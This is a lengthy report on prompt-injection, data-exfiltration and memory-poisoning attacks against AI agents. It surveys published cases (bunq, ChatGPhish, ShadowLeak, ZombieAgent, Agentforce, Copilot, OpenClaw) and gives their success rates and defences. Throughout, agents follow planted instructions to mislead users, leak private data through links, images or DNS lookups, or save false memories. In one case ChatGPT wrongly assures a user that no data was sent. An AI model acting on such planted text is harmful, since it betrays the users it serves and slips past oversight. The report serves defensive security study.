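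Kearns then redesigned the application, dividing the work among several agents with narrower access and adding checks around them. Attacks that tried to disclose data, misuse tools or replace the report with something else fell from 26 successes in 120 trials to 3. But instructions in the text fields that aimed to change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis succeeded in 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 of 30 after. Writing a diagnosis in the report is part of the agent's job, so restricting its tools doesn't prevent it from writing a false one. Kearns also notes that an altered report looks like a normal one, so a doctor may act on it before anyone notices. All five models were small and cheap, and larger models might have resisted more attacks.

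Planted text may be able to mislead an agent without giving it an order. The attack in *The Model Knows Better* (2026) adds to the end of a patient record one passage that argues for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data might treat this passage as data and rely on it. A second agent may not help much, because every agent in the systems tested reads the same record, including the false passage.

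*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) examines how severe the resulting errors could be. In 582 of its test cases, a retrieved medical document, such as a fake guideline update, contains hostile instructions. Another language model graded the answers for clinical harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Across 13 models, more of the failures were only moderately severe when the hostile text was in a document than when it was in the user's question. However, the tests always gave the model the hostile document, so they do not measure how easily an attacker could get one into a clinic's files. The grading is also uncertain, because two other models agreed with the grader in only 75 to 79 percent of the cases compared on whether a planted document had caused severe harm.

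Images can carry instructions too. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) added text to medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, sometimes so small or faint that a person would probably miss it. GPT-4o failed to report the cancer in 22 percent of trials with unaltered images or prompts, and in 89 percent of trials with an attack. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the figures describe 2024 models rather than today's agents. This kind of attack remains plausible because hospitals often receive scans from outside imaging centres.

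Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) reported in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* that prompt injection succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations, including some where the model advised taking drugs that can cause severe birth defects. Their software inserted the hostile text into the patient's own message, not into medical records. A real attacker would need some way to alter messages before they reached the model, such as malicious code in the patient's browser.

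In another case, described in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), researchers acting as users gave a chatbot from the health company Doctronic fake regulatory updates, after which it tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin. Doctronic told MedCity News (2026) that the change affected only a single session and did not authorize a prescription. These results may overstate the danger from planted documents, because direct attacks generally worked better than instructions in clinical notes or tool results against the simulated medical agents in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026).

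These experiments show that text in a record can change what a model reports about a patient. None of them followed a stranger's document through a real clinic's import process, into a patient portal and on to a personal agent, so it is unknown how easily an outsider could get text to the three-account user's agent by that route.

### The €0.02 transfer at bunq

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, showed that the description attached to a bank transfer could make bunq's AI assistant act against the bank's own customer. Bunq is a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The researchers published the case in April 2026 for Blue41, a company that sells security for AI agents.

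The attacker sent a bank customer €0.02 and put instructions for the banking app's assistant in the payment description. The attacker did nothing else and didn't need malicious software or access to the customer's phone. When the customer later opened the app and asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the payment records, including this transfer, and passed them to its language model. The model followed the instructions in the description, and the assistant showed the customer a fraudulent (phishing) message that appeared to come from the bank and asked them to confirm their identity again.

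Unlike most phishing emails, which have to imitate a bank, this message appeared inside the bank's real app and came from its real assistant, which could also mention the customer's actual transactions. A customer who had learned to distrust links in emails might still trust it. The attacker would have needed the target's account details and an account to pay from, which leaves more of a trail than an anonymous email does. The customer would also have had to fall for the message before losing anything.

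Bunq's existing filters against prompt injection caught a crude attempt with high confidence but missed a description that looked like ordinary transaction data. According to Vissers and Van hamme, the text became dangerous only when the assistant retrieved it and used it to write an answer, so a filter that checked the description alone had little to detect.

Blue41 and bunq discussed giving the model fewer transaction descriptions, separating them more clearly from instructions, restricting the links the assistant can show, and monitoring its answers for unusual content. Blue41 says it and the bank then confirmed together that the changes had fixed the vulnerability, but it does not specify which of these remedies bunq adopted.

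The case is good evidence that a payment description can carry an attack into a real banking product. It is weaker evidence of how often such an attack would work, because Vissers and Van hamme describe a controlled demonstration and give no success rate. Blue41 also has a commercial interest in persuading banks that their own filters are not enough, but David C reaches the same conclusion about filters in an article published by the UK government's security agency, which has no product to sell.

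A personal agent connected to a bank account may read the same kind of description. Bunq's assistant could mislead its customer, but if an agent can also search an inbox and send email, an attacker who plants instructions has more functions to exploit.

### False alerts in ChatGPT's summaries

A month after the bunq case, the security company Permiso described a similar deception that needed no access to the victim's accounts. In *ChatGPhish*, the attacker adds instructions to a web page, such as the description of a software project. When a user reading the page in Firefox asks ChatGPT to summarize it, ChatGPT produces a genuine summary and then adds a false security alert about the user's account, with a working link to the attacker's site.

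The fault lies in ChatGPT rather than Firefox, which only passes it the page. The model follows instructions in the page's text, and ChatGPT's interface displays the resulting links and images without showing that they came from someone else. One version of the attack displayed a QR code instead of a link. A user who scans it opens the attacker's site on a phone, where the protections in the computer's browser don't apply. ChatGPT also loaded images from the attacker's server automatically, which could reveal the user's internet address and the time of the summary.

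The ChatGPhish alert had to be more general than the bunq message, which could use real details from the customer's account. But the alert could reach far more people, because the attacker did not have to send anything to a particular person. The attack exploits users' trust in ChatGPT's answers and does not compromise ChatGPT itself, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026).

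Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI's bug reporting program on April 29, 2026. The program could not reproduce it from that report. It rejected a more detailed second report as not applicable, then later marked it as a duplicate of someone else's earlier report. Permiso published its findings on May 29 without reporting a fix. It recommends separating material from web pages more clearly from the assistant's own output, which would help users even when the model follows the planted text. Like Blue41, Permiso sells security products for AI agents.

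### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026 the security company Manifold described an attack on Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that lets its AI model Claude work in a person's browser. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack required a second, malicious extension that could already run code on Claude's website. The malicious extension could imitate a user's click to start one of nine tasks that Anthropic had built into Claude for Chrome, without hiding any instructions in an email or web page. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or most recent Google document and its comments.

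By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic one. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) says that any extension a user installs could hijack Claude in this way, but according to The Hacker News, only extensions with access to Claude's site could do so.

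In April another security company, LayerX, found that an extension could give Claude arbitrary commands. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside callers to the nine tasks. Manifold reported the remaining flaw on May 21. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, but The Hacker News found no patch on July 14. Manifold proposes that the extension reject any click generated by software.

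Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection because an outsider causes a prompt to reach Claude. That stretches the term, since Anthropic wrote the prompt and the attacker forged the user's decision to run it. A search for hostile text would therefore find nothing, and even a model that perfectly resisted planted instructions would receive what looked like a normal request. The attack worked on all three Claude models Manifold tried.

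### Wrong actions and false messages

These attacks can harm a user in two ways. The agent may do something the user did not want, as in OpenAI's inbox example and Zenity's shared document. It may also tell the user something false, as in the bunq and ChatGPhish cases, and the user may then do what the attacker wants. OpenAI's apartment example is of this second kind, since the agent only makes a recommendation and the user signs the lease. Kearns's altered diagnoses are too, although they would mislead a doctor rather than the user.

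Approval steps can stop a wrong action if the user reads the request carefully. They do much less against false messages, because an agent normally doesn't need approval to answer a question. A false answer could also lead the user to approve a harmful action later. Making an agent read-only would prevent it from sending money or email, but bunq's assistant needed neither ability to show a phishing message.

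Who bears a loss can also depend on whether the customer or the agent was deceived. In the United States, a customer who believes a false message and sends money usually bears the loss, but it is unsettled who is responsible when an agent makes the transfer because of planted instructions.

False messages to the user may also be harder to notice afterwards than an email to a stranger, which appears in the sent folder, or a payment, which appears on a statement. If an agent wrongly tells the user with three accounts that a biopsy result was normal, the user might cancel the follow-up appointment, and the clinic would assume they had changed their mind.

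## How private data leaves the agent

Hidden instructions may lead an agent to a folder of bank statements and have it summarize them, but the attacker gains nothing until the information reaches a place where they can read it. The agent may send it by an obvious route, such as an email, or through ordinary computing operations that few users would recognize as sending anything.

### The lethal trifecta

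In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker can influence), and a way to communicate with the outside. He named this combination the "lethal trifecta".

An attacker can steal data through injection only if the agent holds private data, reads text from outsiders, and can communicate outward. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing, and one that never reads outsiders' text can't receive their instructions. If the agent can't communicate outward, it may still collect the data on the attacker's orders, but it can't send it to the attacker. Removing any one of these conditions therefore stops this kind of theft, even if the model obeys every planted instruction.

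A useful personal agent normally has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. An email connector alone can provide all three, as it does for the user with three accounts. The patient portal and bank account add more private data, and web search adds more text from strangers and a second way to send data out.

In later posts (*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*), Willison argues that the outward channel is usually the easiest of the three to remove, because an agent can more easily stay useful without it than without private data or incoming text. His 2025 article lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had found such leaks since April 2023. He writes that the companies fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by removing the outward channel.

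A company can only close routes in its own product, though. A user who adds one company's tool for reading documents and another's for posting messages may create a new route for private data to leave, even if each tool is safe alone. Dots work with so many apps that probably no one has checked most of the possible combinations.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a stricter version of the rule for a model that someone has already corrupted. Data leaks only if five conditions all hold: the agent has access to a secret, a trigger sets off the malicious behaviour, the agent has the authority to act, there is a permitted path out, and an adversary can receive or decode the result. An agent that emails a test result to the wrong clinic has breached the patient's privacy, but the last condition isn't met unless an adversary can read that clinic's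 mail.

### Harm outside the rule

The trifecta concerns theft through planted instructions, but an agent with no outward channel can still do damage. It could delete a clinic's letter or mislead its user. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for an optional setting that limits outgoing requests, warns that hostile text in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer. A deceived user may also send the data out themselves, as the bunq customer could have by responding to the phishing message.

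Private data can also leave when nobody has planted malicious content. The Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026) describes an October report by Google Research, written with the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum and the security researcher Dawn Song. In one example, an assistant tells a restaurant about its user's dietary restrictions and a pharmacy about the user's medication times. Each recipient needs the information it gets, but a third party who saw both messages could work out the user's illness, which the assistant never disclosed. The researchers recommend giving agents only the information and permissions that a task requires, and asking the user before sending sensitive data.

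The trifecta is a good guide to which agents are exposed, but it can't predict how often attacks on them will succeed. Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily trick" an agent that meets all three conditions. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* reported that most of the known attempts to make ChatGPT send secrets to a third party failed because the model refused. In August, Anthropic published a test it had commissioned of its coding agent, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack that he doubted the agent's safeguards could stop. The best models may no longer be easy to trick.

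### The ways out

Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless". Most of the routes that researchers have demonstrated fall into four classes: messages, web requests, content that loads when someone views it, and technical traffic that the designers had not thought of as communication.

**Messages.** An agent can leak private data in emails, portal messages, chat posts and comments on shared documents, which usually leave a record that the user can find later. The risk depends on who can see what the agent writes, and that may be the public rather than a named recipient. In one case from 2025, an agent connected to GitHub, a service where programmers share code, could read private projects and reveal their contents in a change it proposed to a public one. OpenAI advises businesses that want strict protection not to let an agent write anything, even in an app they trust, unless they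 can confirm that an attacker won't see what it wrote.

**Web requests.** To open a web page, a program sends the page's address to the site, and an address can include extra text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that sites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An attacker who runs the site can therefore read whatever the agent put in the address. Calling a browsing agent "read-only" is misleading, because even if it can't change anything in the user's accounts, it may still be able to send their contents to a stranger.

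An agent restricted to a list of approved sites can still send private data to an attacker, even if every site on the list is reputable. Some reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, and others let anyone open an account. The security company PromptArmor used an open account to get files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork could contact only certain sites, including Anthropic's own, so PromptArmor's attack had it upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

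OpenAI now checks the exact web address instead of the site. ChatGPT may open an address automatically if it is already in an independent index of the public web, since such an address is unlikely to contain a user's private data. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude's chat product. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a malicious site could exploit this exception, because Claude's choice of which links to open could reveal information to the site. The attack obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception.

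**Images and links.** An agent can also leak data without contacting anyone itself. If its answer includes an image stored on another site, the user's browser requests the image as soon as the answer is displayed, which sends that site any private text the agent put in the image's address. A link can leak data in the same way, but normally only if the user clicks it or the app loads a preview automatically.

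Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, another office agent, had a weakness of this type in May 2026. It could send its own user emails without approval, and those emails could contain images from outside sites. Although the emails never left the user's mailbox, opening one could pass an attacker the links needed to download the user's files.

**Technical traffic.** Computers exchange many messages that users never write or see. For example, a program must look up a site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, before connecting to it. Other servers may pass the request along until it reaches one that the name's owner controls. The name can contain data, so the lookup can deliver that data to the owner even if the program never connects to the site.

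Two attacks on Agentforce, which the business software company Salesforce sells for work on customer records, show that an attacker can switch to another class of route when one is blocked. In both, an outsider submitted instructions to the agent through a public enquiry form. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security got data out through an image. Salesforce then added a control that stops its agents from producing links to unapproved sites. A year later, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the security company Zenity had evaded this control with name lookups. Salesforce fixed the second flaw on August 18, 2026, before Zenity published it.

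*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a December 3 disclosure from the security company Cato Networks, describes three routes by which attackers could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and documents. All three were open at the same time, and each attack began with an email that the victim did not have to open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the data could leave through an image that Microsoft's Bing service fetched, through a link in a document that Copilot had created and Microsoft's systems later processed, or through code running in a workspace that was supposed to be offline. Microsoft closed the three routes between September 17 and November 15. Cato knows of no customers harmed by attackers. The same team had found a similar flaw in Copilot in 2025, and each ability that Microsoft had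 added gave them something new to try.

### ShadowLeak

The ShadowLeak attack used a web request to steal private data through ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads many sources and writes a long report about them. The attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions to a user who had connected Gmail to Deep Research. When the user asked Deep Research to work through their email in a task that also involved the web, it read the attacker's email, searched the mailbox for personal details and opened a web address that delivered them to the attacker.

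Radware (2025), the security company that found the flaw, emphasized that the request came from OpenAI's own servers. A company monitoring its employees' computers and network would therefore have had nothing to observe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* adds that Deep Research did not prompt the user to confirm and displayed nothing. Blocking images would not have stopped this attack because, unlike earlier attacks on AI assistants, it did not depend on the user's screen loading one.

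The ShadowLeak demonstration took only names and addresses from the researchers' own mailbox, but the same access could have exposed other mail in a personal or company account. After a long period of trial and error, the researchers' email worked every time. In 2025, outside researchers reported a very similar attack email to OpenAI. It worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one particular request from the user.

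Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. It noticed in August that the attack no longer worked, and OpenAI confirmed the fix on September 3. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw, according to Insurance Journal. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims had little chance of noticing a theft that left no trace on their own devices, and only OpenAI was likely to have useful records.

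OpenAI also restricted how ChatGPT could alter web addresses, but Radware soon found a way past that restriction (eWeek, *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*). Radware (2026) announced the new attack, ZombieAgent, in January.

### Name lookups from ChatGPT's code workspace

ChatGPT can write and run programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet, in a closed workspace on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had designed the workspace to keep these programs off the internet. The workspace blocked ordinary connections but still allowed domain name (DNS) lookups. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that these lookups could carry a user's private data to an outside server.

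The attacker first had to get a malicious prompt into the conversation. A user might paste one from a website that advertised it as a way to get better answers or unlock paid features, or open a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has configured, that already contained it. Unlike ShadowLeak, which was zero-click, this attack needed the user's unwitting help. Once the prompt was in place, every later message in that conversation could leak.

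Check Point Research demonstrated the attack with a GPT set up as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results containing the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for an interpretation. The GPT answered normally, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment. A thief might find the assessment more useful than the original file, because the model had already picked out the important information. The same method would have worked on a summary of someone's debts or taxes.

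When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said that it had not. The model assumed that the workspace could not send anything out, so it did not count the lookups as a transfer, and its answer was worthless as evidence. *Silent Egress* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about safety tests that examine only what an agent writes, and uses recorded network traffic to check whether data has left.

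An attacker could also use the channel in reverse, to send commands into the workspace and receive the results. Neither the commands nor the results appeared in the conversation, so the model's usual safety checks did not apply to them.

OpenAI had already found the underlying problem when Check Point Research reported it, and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. Check Point Research's account, published on March 30, describes demonstrations and does not report any theft from real users.

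### Transfers that no approval step covered

When a custom GPT tried to send data to another company's service through the official route, ChatGPT showed the user the data and its destination and asked for permission. The personal-doctor GPT avoided this request by sending data through the workspace, which had no approval step because its designers believed that no data could leave it.

ShadowLeak exploited a similar gap. Deep Research was designed to open web pages, and the product did not treat opening one as a transfer of the user's data. Copilot Cowork likewise did not ask before emailing its own user. An approval step covers only the actions that its designers recognized as data transfers. In all three cases, the user had no request to refuse, so a more careful user would have been no safer.

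OpenAI describes a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation in any address ChatGPT is about to open. If it finds any, it either blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent. The check now covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. Domain name lookups by programs in a workspace are a different kind of traffic and need their own safeguard. A safer design would block all traffic from the workspace except for specific exceptions, so that routes the designers overlooked would be blocked too.

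Even a user who recognizes the transfer may not stop it. In an August 2026 Anthropic study quoted by Willison, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that requested permission to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused. People might be more careful with their own medical records than with a command in a paid test, but OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can lead users to click through warnings without thinking.

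## Attacks that persist in memory, settings and add-ons

A personal agent keeps notes between tasks so that its user doesn't have to explain the same things every day. The model rereads these notes when it starts a new task.

An attacker who gets one false item into those notes can affect tasks unrelated to the original email or web page. Suppose the three-account user's agent reads a stranger's email in March and saves a false new address for the clinic's paperwork. In June the user asks the agent to send the clinic an insurance form, and the agent sends it to the stranger. A filter that checks June's messages for hostile text would miss the attack because those messages contain none.

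Security researchers use the term "memory poisoning" for planting false facts or instructions in what an agent stores and uses later. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says the effect of an ordinary prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, while memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards".

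### Facts, settings and skills

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, divide what OpenClaw stores into three parts:

- **Knowledge** is the agent's memory of facts, preferences and habits.
- **Identity** covers the files that define the agent's character and rules, along with a profile of its owner.
- **Capability** covers installed skills, which are packages of instructions, often with programs, that let the agent do something new.

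Each part gives an attacker a different kind of influence. False knowledge changes what the agent takes to be true. In one test, the agent asked for confirmation before refunding a batch of payments, but after the researchers added a made-up record of regular refunds, it issued them without asking. A false entry in the identity files can change whom the agent trusts. When the researchers listed their own web address as the owner's backup location, the agent uploaded login keys there. It still recognized the keys as sensitive but treated the destination as approved.

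A malicious skill may do harm without manipulating the model. In one test, a skill that looked up internet addresses also contained a hidden program. When the user asked for a lookup, the agent returned the right answer while the program, whose code the model had never read, deleted the agent's whole workspace.

### Tests on a live agent

Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. They owned all the accounts and kept Stripe in test mode. Their 12 scenarios covered six kinds of harm: leaks of financial data, leaks of identity or location data, leaks of other sensitive material such as psychiatric notes, financial loss, social harm such as a forged email ending a contract, and destruction of data.

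In most tests the researchers first planted the false material and then, in a new session, sent a request that could trigger the harm. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five runs.

| What was poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
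| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's design rather than in a particular model. This is most convincing for skills, where Opus 4.6 almost never followed malicious instructions written in a skill's description (3.3 percent) but ran the hidden programs every time. A better model can help when it reads the hostile material, but not when the agent runs a program without reading it. The choice of model mattered a good deal for false facts and settings, and newer models may do better than the four tested.

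The rates measure what happens after an attacker has gained a foothold, and offer little evidence of how easily a stranger could gain one. The researchers planted false facts and settings by messaging the agent directly, as its owner would, and installed the malicious skills themselves. Half of the knowledge tests put the false claim earlier in the same conversation instead of in lasting memory. Stored claims seem more persuasive, since Opus 4.6 acted on 80 percent of the false facts in its memory file but only 40 percent of those from the conversation.

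The researchers then tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model that had given in most often.

| Defence | Knowledge poisoned | Identity poisoned | Capability poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts added to memory | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules added to settings | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| A skill with a checklist to run before risky actions | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

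The checklist worked best, probably because it made the agent examine each action rather than just giving it more to read. But it worked well only when the researchers loaded it at the start of every session. When they installed it and let the agent decide when to use it, attacks using poisoned knowledge still succeeded 71.7 percent of the time.

Another measure was to instruct the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its memory or settings and wait for approval. The average success rate of planted changes fell from 87 percent to 5 percent, but the agent also made no more than 13.2 percent of legitimate changes with any model. Wang and colleagues see a trade-off between an agent's ability to learn and its safety. Their figures may overstate this trade-off, because they looked for changes already in the files and so would have counted an update awaiting approval as blocked, even though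 the owner could approve it in daily use.

### Malicious add-ons

An attacker who publishes a malicious skill only needs the user to install it. Wang and colleagues cite two investigations of ClawHub, a site where people share skills for OpenClaw. The security company Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills there, and another, Snyk, reported 1,467 malicious payloads. These counts can't be added together because one is of skills and the other is of payloads, and neither measures how many people installed the skills.

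OpenClaw users are especially exposed because a skill's program runs on their own machine. A hosted agent would more likely run the program in the provider's workspace, which protects the files on the user's laptop but may not protect the connected accounts. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theft of files from Claude Cowork also began with a skill file.

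Wang and colleagues recommend running a skill's programs in isolation, asking the owner before a program runs, and signing skills so that an agent can verify who made them. A signature shows only who published a skill, so the owner still has to decide whether to trust that publisher.

### A memory planted by one email

A stranger who can only send email has a harder task than the attackers in Wang's tests. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can send only one email, sees no response, and doesn't know which model the agent uses or what its memory already contains. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, its reply doesn't reveal this to the user, and the memory affects what the agent does in a later session.

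The researchers wrote 108 test cases covering health and safety, financial loss, false information, cybersecurity and disrupted work. They trained a small language model on 52 of the cases to write hostile emails, then tested it on the other 56. Each hostile email arrived in an inbox among harmless ones. The agent read it either during a scheduled check, when the user might see no reply, or when the user asked about new mail.

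| Model | Agent | All three conditions met, scheduled check | All three conditions met, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | OpenClaw | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Built with Claude Code SDK | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | OpenClaw | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | OpenClaw | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Built with Claude Code SDK | 71.4% | 48.2% |

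MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2 percent of cases, but it did well in the last column because it tended to include its reasoning in its replies, which revealed the attack.

The emails also worked on agents that the researchers had not used in training. With GPT-5.4 and a scheduled check, they succeeded 80.4 percent of the time on NanoClaw and 82.1 percent on Hermes. The success rate was 85.7 percent on OpenClaw when a separate memory database called Mem0 replaced its memory files. Hand-written emails that simply asked the agent to quietly save something never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so this attack currently takes some expertise, or a tool made by someone who has it.

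These rates are probably higher than an attacker would get in practice. The researchers started with 200 possible cases, inserted the false memory themselves, and kept only the cases in which it changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. They also assumed that the email had passed any spam filter. They tested the memory in a new session rather than after weeks of ordinary use, during which the agent might revise or drop the entry.

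Existing detectors did poorly. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed about 92 percent of the hostile emails. AgentDoG, which examines everything an agent does during a task, missed about 93 percent of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40 percent of those on the Claude-based agent.

Simply having the user ask the agent what it had checked and what actions it had taken was much better at exposing the change. With this request, the attack's success rate on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0 to 1.8 percent. On Sonnet 4.6 it fell only to 23.2 percent. The request mostly made the change visible rather than preventing it, since OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9 percent of cases. The user would then have to notice the false memory in the reply and delete it.

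### Attempts outside the laboratory

Businesses are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants, mainly as advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 prompts with which 31 companies tried to make assistants remember them favourably, for instance as a trusted source. The companies typically hid the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. A user who clicked it got a summary, and the assistant might also save the company's recommendation.

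All of the companies were legitimate businesses, but some gave health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm. An assistant that has learned to trust a site might also trust any comments strangers post there. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

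### ZombieAgent

ZombieAgent, the successor to ShadowLeak, could use ChatGPT's memory to turn a single data theft into a continuing one. In the version that used memory, the user had to give ChatGPT a file from the attacker. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, instructions in the file added two rules to ChatGPT's memory. One made ChatGPT read and obey an email from the attacker before answering each of the user's messages. The other made it save any sensitive information the user shared. The rules also applied in new chats, because ChatGPT read the same memory there.

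OpenAI had tried to keep memory and connectors apart by preventing a chat from using memory after it had used a connector, but a chat could still read memory first and then use a connector.

Radware's "zero-click" label fits the version of the attack that stole data through an email, but the memory version needed the user to share a file once. In another demonstration, the researchers altered a stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice.

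Radware describes only its own demonstrations of ZombieAgent, mentions no victims and gives no evidence that criminals used it. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* also attributes the takeover to researchers. However, a machine-written summary in OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) says that "incidents of data theft had already occurred". The error may come from Radware's press release, which says attackers are "already exploiting" a blind spot in how companies monitor agents. The release's legal notice lists that sentence among its forward-looking statements.

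Radware reported the problem on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware does not explain the fix. *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that OpenAI restricted which links from emails the agent may open. Such a restriction would block one way of sending out stolen data, but it would not remove a false entry from the agent's memory.

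### The promptware kill chain

Security engineers use the term "kill chain" for the stages of an attack, since breaking one stage may stop the rest. Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has developed into something like malicious software, which they call promptware, and they divide it into seven stages:

1. Initial access: hostile text reaches the model through prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
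3. Reconnaissance: the misled model finds out which files, accounts and tools it can use.
4. Persistence: the hostile text stays somewhere the agent will read it again.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends the agent new orders over time.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, apps or people.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the data, money or other result they wanted.

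Attackers can skip stages, and none of the 36 published attacks that Brodt and colleagues examined went through more than five. Command and control depends on persistence, because an attacker can't keep directing an agent that no longer has the first instructions. Command and control was rare, and only two attacks achieved it through prompts alone. One of them stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching new commands.

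Of the 21 attacks from 2025 and January 2026, 12 persisted, compared with none of the three from 2023. This count uses a broad definition of persistence. In six of the 12, the instructions stayed in outside material, such as an email or a shared document, and took effect whenever the agent retrieved it. Only four, including ZombieAgent, changed the agent's own memory or settings. One used a code repository, and one persisted only until the session ended. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so 12 in 21 is not an estimate of how often real attacks persist.

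### Finding and removing what an attacker planted

Deleting a hostile email stops an attack only if the agent has to reread that email for the attack to work. Anything the agent has already copied from the email into memory remains. In the ZombieAgent case, deleting the attacker's email would have left ChatGPT with a saved instruction to look for such emails, and the attacker could have sent another. Deleting only the memory can also fail, because the agent may reread the email and save the same thing again.

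Users of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot can view their saved memories and delete entries they don't recognize. OpenClaw keeps its memory and settings in readable text files, but the owner has to open them on the machine where the agent runs. A memory database such as Mem0 can be harder to inspect. Zhang and colleagues assume that few people check any of these routinely, and the amount to check grows with use.

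A planted entry may look ordinary, such as a contact or a preferred website. Wang and colleagues consider false preferences harder to detect than false facts, because software can't check a preference against an outside record. The owner can often recognize a false preference, though, because they know whether they chose a particular backup location, for example. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give its sources. The explanation may reveal a planted memory, but it comes from the model that the memory has influenced, so the stored entries are better evidence.

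A false memory can survive several controls that a user might expect to clear it. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it. Turning saved memory off leaves existing memories in place. Disconnecting an app stops future access, but OpenAI keeps the conversations that already used the app's data. To remove a piece of information completely, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first appeared, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. The changes may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

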